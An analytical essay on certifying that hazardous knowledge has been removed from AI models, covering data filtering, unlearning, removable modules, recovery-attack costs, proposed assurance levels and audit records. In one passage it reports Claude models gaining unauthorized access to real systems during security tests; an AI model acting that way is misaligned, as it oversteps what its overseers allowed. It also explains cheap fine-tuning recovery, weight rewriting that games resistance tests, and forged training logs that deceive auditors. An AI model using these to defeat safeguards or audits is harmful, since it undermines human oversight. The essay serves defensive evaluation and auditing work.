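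Maiwald and colleagues call strict data filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models so far, but estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run takes close to 10 chip-hours, which costs about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

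The two statements are compatible because one compares filtering with other defenses and the other gives the cost of defeating it. If 10,000 steps cost $50, 16 steps at the same rate would cost about eight cents. This comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differ, but it shows how a defense can be hundreds of times stronger than others and still be cheap to defeat.

The $50 may also be slightly too low. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting for that long. The safest reading is that $50 is the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran, and that a full recovery might cost somewhat more. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

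A model trained on perfectly filtered data meets the definition of removal automatically, because it is the reference model. It can still be taught the subject with little training, because it already reads English and knows general biology. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in pretraining. An attack this small doesn't show that the filter failed to keep the knowledge out. A developer could therefore truthfully claim removal and still release a model that is easy to make dangerous.

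The data may be the larger expense. The $50 does not include the cost of obtaining a suitable collection of documents. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, and guess that collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Really hazardous material could be harder to get, or easier if much of it is in published papers. For protein models, most of the relevant sequences are public, so the $80 is probably close to the full cost.

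### Whether the missing data explains the slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the explanation for the *Deep Ignorance* results. One can write the same model with different weights, much as one can write a half as 2/4, and its answers stay the same. But the rewritten model may learn faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues made a cheap change of this kind to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and then trained them on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps:

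| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, the rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the reported resistance is an artifact of how the developers happened to write the weights. Their results on new questions are less decisive, because the rewriting closed only about 9 of the 15 points between the two models. With only three runs, the remaining 6 points could be noise or a real effect of filtering. They also trained on test questions instead of papers, and for a small fraction of the original study's 10,000 steps. They acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to these runs and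 this budget.

The last row of the table is the more worrying one for a certifier. Rosati and colleagues made an unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one, even though it kept all its knowledge. A developer could do the same, on purpose or by accident, and pass a test that used a single standard attack. Testers can guard against this by letting the attacker rewrite the model before training it and by trying several training settings.

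Rosati and colleagues also prove a more general point, that the absence of information doesn't guarantee slow recovery. They use a deliberately simple model whose internal representation holds no information about the answers, yet which recovers them in one training step. This is consistent with the $50 estimate, and it means that a recovery test would still be necessary even with a mathematically perfect certificate of removal.

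### Removable modules

A developer that relied on filtering would need to train two models to offer virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else. Five versions would need five training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach called GRAM that needs less training. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Virology text always trains the virology module but updates the shared weights only part of the time, so most of the specialized knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then switch the module off, or delete it before releasing the weights.

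They measure the result with a compute ratio. Let *s* be the number of training steps after which an ordinary model, trained on everything, first predicts a subject's text as well as the model under test. Let *S* be the number of steps at which that ordinary model finishes training. Then

compute ratio = *s* / *S*.

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The ideal is 0 for a removed subject and at least 1 for everything else. The measure is similar to the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown, but the teams calculate their baselines differently, so inverting one does not give the other.

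In a trial on children's stories, with story topics standing in for capabilities, GRAM had a ratio of 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one removed topic, the ratios were 0.61 for GRAM and 0.65 for the filtered models. A model that knows English can predict most of a story about a deadline without having read one before, so a high ratio on a removed topic can reflect general language skill. A tester should therefore compare it with a filtered model's ratio before deciding that removal failed.

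Roland and colleagues then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering in both what the model lost and what it kept. Fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method used for comparison, but not that of GRAM. When the researchers labeled only half the training data, GRAM's average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering leaves unlabeled virology text in the training data, whereas with GRAM much of the knowledge from such text seems to end up in the virology module anyway. Since no developer can label everything correctly, this may be GRAM's most practical advantage.

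Both GRAM and filtering also removed capabilities more effectively as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models get most of their ability in any subject from general language, while large ones depend more on specialized text, which filtering removes from the training data.

The recovery test was very light, giving the attacker 512 passages per subject, or about half a million tokens. That is roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. At Maiwald and colleagues' prices, one pass over that much text would cost about five cents for the 5-billion-parameter model. Larger models were tested with the same amount of text, so part of their apparent gain in robustness may come from less thorough testing. Roland and colleagues say this amount represents a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data, but nobody has published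 what a full recovery would cost.

Modules create another risk if the developer keeps them. Switching a module back on restores the capability to about the level of an ordinary model, so someone who stole a virology module could undo the removal without training the model further. Cryptographic erase has a similar problem, because the owner has to account for every copy of the key. A developer that releases the weights without the module should destroy the module or state in the claim that it still exists and who holds it.

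### Doubts inside the frontier companies

Staff at the companies that build the largest models have published some of the best evidence for filtering and several reasons to doubt it. Most discouragingly, OpenAI concluded that halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss had no substantial effect. One reply is that halving is a very weak filter, because a model trained on half the papers on a virus will still be exposed to most of the facts.

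OpenAI's biosecurity filter did not stop gpt-oss-120b from doing well on WMDP. The filter may have had a narrower target, or a large model may be able to work out much of what a filter removes. Filtering became more effective with model size in all three studies that measured the trend. But the largest model in those studies had 5 billion parameters, less than one twentieth as many as gpt-oss-120b, so it is still reasonable to doubt that filtering works well on much larger models.

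Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford discuss the worry that a filter will miss some of the text it should remove and that a good model can learn from the few examples left. They found that filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. Their remedy is to set the filter to remove more text, including some that is harmless, and make up for the loss with more training. That worked in their experiments, but it weakens harmless abilities and uses more computing, and a removal claim should report both effects.

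Another common worry is that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject won't recognize dangerous questions about it and so can't learn to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. The worry seems justified for some filters.

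Roland and colleagues, who include two Anthropic researchers, warn that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. They also expect some developers to avoid GRAM because it complicates training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. If so, the case for filtering is much stronger for virology than for cyberattacks, where Opus 5 improved greatly without dedicated training. Roland and colleagues did remove cybersecurity papers, but they measured only how well the model predicted such text and did not test whether it could break into computer systems.

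### The results side by side

The costs below exclude finding or buying data, and the rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Models tested | Effect before attack | Collateral damage | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight unlearning methods (Che and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WMDP biology fell from 70% to 24–32% | MMLU fell from 64% to 52–63%, and two methods ruined fluency | As few as 16 steps; scores returned to 57–71%, except TAR at 36% |
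| Durable refusals, TAR and SEAM (Kuo and colleagues) | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Models answered mostly under 10% of harmful requests | Generally worse at following ordinary instructions | No fine-tuning needed; 16–96% of requests answered |
| Unlearning plus distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 100-million-parameter models and Gemma-2-2B | Small models behaved much like filtered ones | MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma | Close to a filtered model for small models; no price published |
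| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | About chance on WMDP biology without answer options | None observed | Up to 10,000 steps, or about $50 |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | About 13 times as many tokens as RMU; no price published |
| Filtering viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Protein models, 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Correlation on viral mutations down 0.124 at the largest size | Almost none | $47–79 at the largest size |
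| Filtering viral DNA | Evo 2 | Unknown, because no unfiltered twin exists | Unknown | About $760 for a partial recovery |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 26 million to 5 billion parameters | Close to filtering | Small | Unknown; tested with only half a million tokens per subject |

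## Levels of assurance and what each lets a developer say

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models much harder than Roland and colleagues attacked their models with removable modules. Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills but published no attempt to restore them. A developer could say that all of these models have reduced capabilities. Security evaluators and auditors separate strong claims from weak ones with assurance levels, which grade how much evidence supports a claim, which attacker it covers, or both. A level that grades both is convenient but easy to misread.

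### Seven levels for security products

Besides scoring attacks, Common Criteria (2022) grades whole evaluations on a scale of seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. The evaluator examines more at each level, and at some levels also tests against a stronger attacker:

| Level | What the evaluator adds | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against the documentation, if necessary without the developer's help | Only a search for publicly known weaknesses |
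| EAL2 | Basic design information and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | The implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal descriptions of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of some security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formal design descriptions and a repeat of all the developer's tests | High |

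Evaluators test against the same strength of attacker at EAL2 and EAL3, and again at EAL6 and EAL7. A buyer who chooses an EAL7 product over an EAL6 one to keep out stronger attackers has misunderstood the label. The higher level in each pair requires more evaluation work, which makes it less likely that the evaluator overlooked a flaw.

The levels also grade the evaluation rather than the product. According to Common Criteria, EAL7 is currently practical only for products with narrow security functions that suit extensive formal analysis. A simple device can therefore earn a higher level than a well-built operating system.

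Developers can raise one part of an evaluation without raising the rest, which is called augmentation. For example, a developer could stay at EAL4 but substitute the vulnerability analysis from EAL6. The hardest attack the product has to resist would then rise from 13 points to 24 on the points scale for attacks, so two "EAL4" products could differ by that much. Developers can't claim a level if they leave out one of its parts.

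The European Union's (2025) rules for its certification scheme, the EUCC, define a separate vulnerability analysis level, which indicates how much work evaluators did to find out whether someone could exploit the product's weaknesses. The rules tie the scheme's assurance levels to the five steps of this analysis. This is closer to what a removal claim needs, because the certificate mainly grades resistance to attack. The five steps also partly reflect depth of evidence, since the evaluator's search becomes more methodical as the attacker gets stronger.

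### From suppression to true forgetting

Shankar and colleagues propose three levels of unlearning. With behavioral suppression, the model stops giving the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts. With representation-level attenuation, the knowledge is also weaker inside the model, but someone may still recover part of it. With true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the material.

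Shankar and colleagues match these levels to three attackers. A black-box attacker can only send prompts, and suppression is enough to stop a casual one. A gray-box attacker also knows something about the model's structure or the unlearning method, and attenuation makes the attack harder. A white-box attacker has the weights, and only true forgetting offers any protection. They consider suppression sufficient to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, but they would require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. No method they reviewed achieves it. In one white-box test they cite, an attack that left an unlearned model's weights unchanged brought its WMDP biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

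This scale grades what happened inside the model, which nobody can observe directly, so a tester has to infer the level from the attacks that failed. The middle level is particularly hard to test. Shankar and colleagues list relearning from a small dataset among the gray-box attacks, but an attacker who knows the model's structure would also need its weights or a fine-tuning service to retrain it.

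The top level has a more serious problem, which is that an attacker with the weights can still teach the model the subject. The filtered protein models needed little training to learn it. This counts against Shankar and colleagues' view that true forgetting withstands every class of attacker because the knowledge is no longer there to recover.

### Levels for auditing AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of companies that build the most capable models:

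| Level | Length | Auditor's access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
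| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights, training data and records of computing use | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They were unsure when AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be feasible, and suggested 2027 at the earliest.

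The AALs grade how confident the auditor is and how far the auditor has ruled out being deceived, not how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could, in principle, conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Each level also has a sample conclusion, which is a good model for wording a removal claim. The AAL-1 example describes the auditors' work before giving their finding. It states that the evaluation lasted three weeks and used only queries to the model, then continues, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks."

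The table describes the auditor's access, not the attacker's. An AAL-3 auditor could spend years inside a company and confirm only that its chat service resists novices. A small team that downloads an open-weight model could run a very expensive attack in a few weeks without seeing any company documents.

### What one label hides

Suppose two groups test a model called Heron. In the first test, auditors spend a year with the company's logs, rerun its evaluations and interview its staff, but attack the model only with prompts. In the second, the company's own engineers spend $2 million trying to retrain the capability into the weights, fail, and publish a one-page summary.

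A panel might reasonably give each test a 3 on a single scale from 1 to 5, but that shared grade would help neither a bank nor a government. A bank that uses Heron through the company's service should rely on the first test. A government deciding whether to let the company release the weights would care more about the second, and would want far more than one page about it.

With a combined grade, a developer can also make up for a weak attack with more paperwork, which is usually cheaper than a stronger attack. Attack results also go out of date faster than training records. A training log from 2026 will still be good evidence in 2029 of what the developer did, but a failed attack from 2026 will be poor evidence of what attackers can do by then.

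Xu and colleagues split the evidence much further, with separate results for whether the target is gone, whether unrelated information is unchanged, whether useful abilities remain, whether the removal resists recovery, whether it lasts through later updates, and whether the tests covered every place the information could be. They illustrate the problem with a single score using OpenUnlearning, a comparison of unlearning methods in which one method's ranking reversed in its favor when the combined score left out privacy. Six results may be more than most readers will use, but at least the attacker and the depth of evidence need separate entries.

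### Five levels for removal claims

Each level below combines ideas from the scales above with results from public tests of AI models. No standards body has adopted these levels. They grade a claim mainly by how much access the attacker has. A claim should state separately who did the testing and how thoroughly they checked the company's account, and the AALs would work for that.

| Level | Evidence needed | Attacker covered | Wording allowed | Wording forbidden |
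|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | A description of what the developer did | None | "We tried to reduce this capability and have not published a test of the result" | "Reduced", "removed", "cannot" |
| Use-tested | Scores in several question formats and under prompting attacks, for a named version | Someone who can only send requests | "Under these prompts, this version did not help with these tasks" | "Removed", "unlearned", "does not know" |
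| Tuning-tested | The same scores after fine-tuning through the developer's service, with a control to show that the fine-tuning works | A customer who can fine-tune the hosted model | "Fine-tuning through our service, within these limits, raised the score to 31 at most" | "Removed", or any statement about stolen or published weights |
| Weights-tested | Several kinds of attack on the exact released files and on a reference model, chosen by an outside team, within a dated budget | Anyone whose resources fit the budget | "With $50,000 and six weeks, testers reached 33 points, against 32 for a model that never saw the material" | "Irrecoverable", "permanently removed", or any result without its budget |
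| Never taught | Records of all training data, an outside search of that data, and scores that match a separately checked reference model's | None by itself | "We left this material out of all training, and the model performs like one that never saw it" | "Tamper-resistant", "safe to release", "cannot learn" |

A developer may use the word "removed" only for a Weights-tested model that does about as well under attack as the reference model, and only if the developer states the budget alongside the claim.

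Some levels have better precedents than others. The Asserted level follows from Xu and colleagues' rule that a claim is unsupported when a test is missing. Use-tested combines behavioral suppression with the query access and careful wording of AAL-1. Tuning-tested has the weakest precedent, because the gray-box attacker only loosely resembles a customer. It needs its own level mainly because some companies let customers fine-tune models without ever releasing the weights.

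The weights-tested level uses the pass condition from Proud and Fram and the Common Criteria practice of naming the attacker. Proud and Fram likewise note that every failure to recover a capability holds only for the budgets and question formats they tried.

The Never taught level has the same goal as true forgetting, and its evidence is the training data and verifiable logs that an AAL-3 auditor would see. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that a developer is likely to be able to add economically to an existing product. As with the levels above EAL4, a developer has to plan for Never taught from the start, before pretraining begins, because no later edit can qualify a model that has been trained on the virology papers.

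Never taught is in the last row, but it isn't the highest level. The levels have names instead of numbers because Never taught describes a model's history, while the other tested levels describe what attackers could do to the model. Weights-tested matters more for a decision about releasing weights, because a model with a perfect training record may still be easy to teach. Never taught is still useful alongside it, since attacks can miss hidden knowledge that a search of the training data might help locate.

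### Comparing the levels with clear, purge and destroy

Use-tested corresponds fairly well to clear, the storage method that protects against simple recovery through a device's normal interface. In both cases the hidden material may remain, and the claim covers only attempts made through the ordinary controls. Tuning-tested has no exact equivalent, but it is closer to clear than to purge because the attacker still works through an interface that the owner provides and can close.

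The weights-tested level corresponds to purge only at the top of its range. A purge must make recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, so a test with a $50,000 budget would fall far short. Even a test with a very large budget would justify less confidence than the calculation behind a good cryptographic erase. The public evidence is far from meeting the purge standard, given how cheaply an attacker could retrain the filtered models.

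A model that was never taught a capability is like a drive that never stored the sensitive files. NIST has no sanitization method for such a drive because there is nothing to erase, but the owner would still need to know the drive's history to be sure of that. Cryptographic erase also requires knowing the drive's history.

Destroy has no counterpart in a model that stays in use. A destroyed drive can no longer store data, but a useful language model can still read, reason and learn from further training, and an attacker can use those abilities to teach it the missing subject. Deleting every copy of a hosted model would count as destruction, but it would also end the service. After an open-weight release, the company can't delete every copy.

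As a partial substitute, Proud and Fram suggest tying a model's refusals to the computations it needs for the task, so that an attacker who removes the refusals also damages the capability. They haven't yet tested this. Simple attacks without fine-tuning bypassed SEAM, the related defense that links harmful and harmless skills.

### Placing four public cases

**Claude Opus 4.7** is at the Asserted level for its reduced cyber capabilities, because Anthropic published no scores that isolate the effect of its experiment. The company's wording is close to what that level allows. Anthropic could make a stronger claim about its service, since the model's low CyberGym score with safeguards on is part of the evidence for the Use-tested level. However, that score doesn't show how well the safeguards hold up against someone trying to get around them.

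**Evo 2** is harder to classify. Its training data is public, so outsiders could check the records that the Never taught level requires, but it has no reference model. The developers reported that it performed poorly on viruses that infect humans, which comes close to meeting the Use-tested level for that task. The later partial recovery of this capability doesn't refute a Weights-tested claim, because the developers never stated a budget or a limit, but they would have to include it in any such claim they made now.

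The *Deep Ignorance* models come closest to Weights-tested. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the weights directly, described the attack and compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one. But the level requires an outside team, and the researchers who built the defense ran the original attacks. The developer could say that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training, provided that the attacker could not also put relevant documents in the prompt. The claim would also have to mention the later result in which rewriting a filtered model's weights made it learn faster. Never taught would require an independent search of the training data for hazardous documents that the filter missed.

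**The removable-module models** also belong under Weights-tested, but the attacker's budget was tiny. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained on about 40 million tokens per sensitive subject, while the attacker used half a million, about 1/80 as many. The researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a claim about the model they tested wouldn't carry over to a finished chatbot.

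These models can't qualify as Never taught, even if their developer deletes the virology module, because they were trained on virology papers. In the main experiment, those papers updated the shared weights about half the time. A developer with poor labels might still do better with modules than with filtering, though it couldn't then say "never taught".

### Whether developers would just aim for the label

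Any set of levels gives developers a target other than safety. The DoD wipe is a discouraging precedent because sellers often offered it without its verification step. A developer that wanted to be Weights-tested could choose the smallest budget allowed, define the capability narrowly, or adjust the weights so that the usual attack restores the capability slowly. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that audits in general could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

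Aiming for a label does little harm if the easiest way to earn it is to do what it stands for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked, and that companies be unable to watch or influence the tests. For removal claims, the outside team should therefore keep its tasks and attacks secret until the developer has submitted the final weights. A developer could still train against attacks in general, which is what the public would want.

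Getting rid of levels wouldn't stop developers from seeking flattering descriptions. A company can already write that it "reduced" a capability without testing anything, which is easier than gaming even a badly designed test.

The reply is weaker against careless shortening, since AI companies would be as tempted as erasure companies to advertise a level without mentioning the attacker. The best protection is probably to make the budget part of the level's name, so that a developer can't cite the level without writing "Weights-tested to $50,000 (2026)". On the published cost estimate, the *Deep Ignorance* models would be "Weights-tested to $50", which readers are unlikely to mistake for a guarantee.

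## Records and access an auditor would need

A developer could put "Weights-tested to $50,000 (2026)" on a model's web page without testing anything. To check the label, an auditor needs documents only the developer has and must run tests on models the developer would normally keep private. Companies that wipe drives already produce a document for a similar purpose, the certificate of sanitization. It is short, and most of its fields have a counterpart for models.

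### The certificate for a wiped drive

In their 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard list what a fully completed certificate should record for each device:

| Field for a drive | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model and serial number | Developer, model name and version, and a cryptographic hash of every released file |
| Type of media, such as magnetic or flash | Architecture, size and number format |
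| The user or computer it came from | The earlier weights and the training data it came from |
| Sensitivity rating before and after (optional) | Scores on the named tasks before and after the removal |
| Method: clear, purge or destroy | Assurance level and attack budget |
| Technique, such as overwriting | Unlearning, data filtering or a deleted module |
| Tool and version | Versions of the filter and the training code |
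| How someone verified the result | Question formats, attacks and controls |
| Where the drive is going | A hosted service, customers who can fine-tune, or open release |
| Name, position, contact details, date, location and signature of whoever verified and validated the result | The same for the testers, and separately for the team that did the removal |
| Backups and where they are (optional) | Every surviving copy of the earlier weights or of a removed module |

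A hash identifies a model better than a serial number identifies a drive, because the serial number stays the same whatever the drive contains.

The row on backups, which is optional on a certificate for a drive, should be compulsory on one for a model. A developer that removes virology knowledge from a model will often still have the earlier weights, and a thief who took those wouldn't need a recovery attack. The auditor also needs the earlier weights to measure what the removal changed. The certificate should state who holds them and when the developer will delete them.

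Data erasure certificates can be very brief. A sample from Oracle lists the start and end of the erasure (2 minutes and 21 seconds apart), the server's chassis number, and each component's type, model, serial number, size, erasure level and status. It adds that random sampling of the data further validated the result. This is probably enough for a drive, because buyers broadly agree on what an empty drive is. A certificate for a model needs far more supporting records, because buyers have no such agreement about what a model without virology is.

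Even a perfect certificate covers only the device it names. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organization loses track of its media, its records can show that it sanitized particular drives, but not all of them. Similarly, a certificate for Heron's 16-bit files would not cover a compressed version or a copy at a contractor. Xu and colleagues note that information can also survive outside the weights, in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents. The certificate should list the versions and connected systems that nobody tested.

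### The audit file

| Item | What it shows | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data inventory | What text the developer kept and left out | It may omit fine-tuning data, or text that an unfiltered model wrote |
| Filter error rates | How much hazardous text got through and how much harmless text the filter removed | High overall accuracy can hide thousands of missed documents |
| Training records | Which runs produced the weights, on what data | The developer may leave out a run or list data it didn't use |
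| Hashes | That the tested and released files are identical | Users of a hosted model have no file to compare |
| Results before and after the removal | The size of the reduction and the collateral damage | "Before" may mean only that the safeguards were off |
| Recovery attempts | What testers tried, spent and regained | Someone may leave out a success, or count many runs of one weak attack |
| Reference model | What a model that never saw the material scores after the same attack | Hazardous text in its training data would make a poor removal look complete |

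The error rates need particular care because a filter with high overall accuracy can still leave many hazardous documents in the data. Suppose a collection of 1 billion documents includes 1 million hazardous ones, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly removing 1% of the rest. The developer can truthfully report 99% accuracy, but 10,000 hazardous documents remain, about 40% as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. A filter that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate, since 99.9% of the documents are harmless.

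An auditor who reads a random sample is unlikely to find the hazardous documents that the filter missed. Only about one in 99,000 of the remaining documents is hazardous, so a sample of 10,000 has roughly a 90% chance of containing none. A better test would plant known hazardous documents, much as researchers planted fingerprints on SSDs. Outside virologists would choose the documents, the auditor would mix them into a copy of the collection that nobody will train on, and the developer would run its filter on that copy. The share of planted documents that gets through estimates the miss rate, though only for documents like the ones the virologists chose.

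A written procedure is weak evidence that a company followed it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block bioweapons content in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't run on the contractor chats until April 2026. An auditor who read only a description of the safeguards would have missed this. For a data filter, the auditor should ask for running totals of the documents that passed the filter and the documents used in training. If 990 million passed the filter and the training run used 995 million, 5 million came from somewhere else.

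Even a company that tries to collect complete records can miss some. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed this in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. An auditor should therefore ask for the underlying records as well as the developer's summary, partly because the request can lead the developer to find records it had missed.

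Before each attempt to recover a removed capability, testers can number it and record its settings and budget, so that an auditor can tell if a result is missing. The file should also include attempts that recover nothing. Suppose testers spend $1,000 on each of 40 settings and only the last one works. Finding the attack cost $40,000, and repeating it costs $1,000. An auditor would need the records of all 40 attempts to see both that the attack works and how much it cost to find.

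The auditor also needs the reference model itself, to attack it in the same way as the released model. In the Heron example, attacking the released model and three reference models with $50,000 of computing each would cost $200,000. Attacking the original Heron as a positive control would add $50,000. An auditor who can't afford this has to trust the developer's figures for the comparison that decides whether the developer may use the word "removed".

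### Why weights can't show what went into them

It would be much simpler if an auditor could inspect the finished weights and see whether the developer had trained on virology papers. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues explain why this doesn't work. At each training step, a model learns from a small batch of records. Each record suggests a change to the weights, called a gradient, and the training algorithm applies the average:

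new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient

In a model with a single weight, a batch of two records with gradients 3 and 5 has the same average gradient, 4, as a batch with gradients 2 and 6. Both batches produce the same new weight, so nobody can tell from that weight which records the developer used. An exact match is much harder to find in a real model, which has billions of weights, but the developer can search through many batches for one that comes close enough.

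An auditor could ask for a training log that includes the weights saved during training and the records used at each step. The auditor could then repeat some steps and check whether they produce the next saved weights. The auditor has to accept small differences, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. The developer takes the genuine log, finds each batch that contains a record it promised to delete, and substitutes a batch without that record that produces nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The log now shows training without the record, and every step passes the check, even though the developer hasn't changed the model.

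Researchers originally designed such logs to catch people who steal models. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent an entire training history, which is hard. A developer faking a deletion already has the real history and needs to alter only a few steps.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine the process that produced the model. This applies even to certified removal, because an auditor can't tell from the finished weights whether the developer ran the certified algorithm.

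Forged training logs are a serious problem for the Never taught level, which depends on a model's history. They matter less for Weights-tested, because forging a log doesn't change the weights or how well a recovery attack works on them. Hiding a whole subject is probably also harder than hiding one record, since the developer would need harmless substitutes for every batch that contained virology. Recording hashes of the data with an outside party during training would make later substitutions easier to detect.

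*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a test that does not require the missing history. Instead of comparing the model with a retrained one, an auditor can apply a statistical test of independence to the model's outputs. This could help with privacy claims, but testing outputs would not be enough for capability claims, as Lee and colleagues showed with their bilingual model.

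### Cryptographic proofs

Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer proves that it performed a particular calculation. A proof of exact arithmetic would remove the tolerance that forging relies on, and could do so without revealing the weights or the data.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced an answer, which was a working prototype by November 2026. The provider first commits to a model, which fixes its weights much as a hash would, and can then prove that each response came from that model. A hash alone can't prove this for a hosted model. The proof would be useful with a service such as Fable 5, where some biology questions go to a different model and a tester might otherwise attribute the refusal or answer to the wrong weights.

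Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of the proofs at 70 to 95 times. If that refers to computation, proving the answers to a 4,200-question test would take as much computation as producing 300,000 to 400,000 ordinary answers. An auditor could do that once, but a company couldn't reasonably do it for every user.

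FlashProve doesn't prove how a developer trained the model. Training involves different calculations, so the overhead of proving it may be quite different, but at the same rate, proving a $10 million training run would cost $700 million to $950 million. An unlearning run is much shorter, so proving one might be affordable sooner. The proof would show that the developer applied a stated edit to stated weights, but not that the edit removed the capability. In storage terms, that is verification but not validation. Similarly, a proof that a model learned only from a particular dataset wouldn't show that the dataset was free of virology.

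### What companies disclose

Much of the audit file consists of test results that companies could publish now. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers had reported about dangerous capabilities before and after adding safeguards. Its authors work at FAR.AI, which later probed the Inkling models.

| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
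|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Results, but no specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (weapons tests) | One general sentence that doesn't identify the version tested | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen | None | A cursory evaluation |
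| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

The companies' labels were not always clear. Anthropic hadn't defined "low-refusal", and Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused some requests. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated what each model knew using WMDP's chemistry questions, which are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw the results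 of only one test could easily have misjudged at least one model.

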